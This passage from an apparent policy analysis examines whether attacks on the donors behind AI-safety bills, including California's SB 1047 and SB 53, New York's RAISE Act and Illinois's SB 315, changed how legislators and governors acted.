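Attacks on the donors did not stop SB 1047 in the legislature. The Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before most of the public argument about it. After a summer of lobbying and criticism, the Senate approved the amended bill by 30 votes to 9. So the whole campaign against the bill, including every argument about its content, can have reduced its yes votes there by only a couple, though it gave several senators who hadn't voted against the bill before a reason to vote no.

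Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. Rogelberg also cites a concern about stifling innovation. Newsom didn't mention the sponsors' donors.

A governor has good reason not to cite donors even if they influenced his decision, so their absence from the veto message proves little. The second bill, SB 53, is better evidence. It had the same author and main sponsors, their funding was just as open to attack, and nearly the same number of senators voted for it. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and praised it for protecting the public while letting the industry grow. The bills differed in content. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the broad liability, and it followed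 recommendations from experts Newsom had appointed. If doubts about the donors had been an important reason for the veto, they would be expected to count against SB 53 as well.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, as part of its lawsuit with Musk. Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding the group, and asked for its communications about SB 53. Encode denied receiving money from Musk. Calvin made the subpoena public in October, and even some OpenAI employees criticised their company. Newsom had already signed the bill by then, so the episode can't show how legislators would have reacted to the accusation. It does show that a group may have to answer questions about its donors through lawyers.

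Opponents could also attack SB 53 because Anthropic supported it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to get regulations that would damage start-ups. This resembles Newsom's charge against Lyft but is harder to make convincing, because Sacks had to argue that Anthropic would gain from rules it would have to follow itself. SB 53 put its heaviest duties on large developers.

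### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November, before Governor Kathy Hochul had decided on the bill. She signed it in December.

Hochul insisted on changes that brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. She defended them on policy grounds, saying she wanted a common standard for the two states while the federal government failed to act. Technology companies had lobbied for a weaker law, and the threat of super PAC spending may have strengthened their position. Any such effect would have come from the opponents' money, not from doubts about who was funding the bill's supporters.

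In July 2026, a month after Bores's defeat, Illinois adopted a stricter requirement than California or New York had. SB 315 is the first state law to require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. It became law even though Leading the Future had spent money in Illinois elections that year and its attacks on Anthropic's influence had received national coverage.

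Attacks on donors could still affect bills that never reach a vote. Molly White, who researches technology companies' political spending, told WYSU that a main purpose of the super PACs is to send a message to other politicians. A legislator who saw Bores face $8 million in hostile ads and months of questions about Anthropic might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, or might sponsor one but ask the AI companies not to help.
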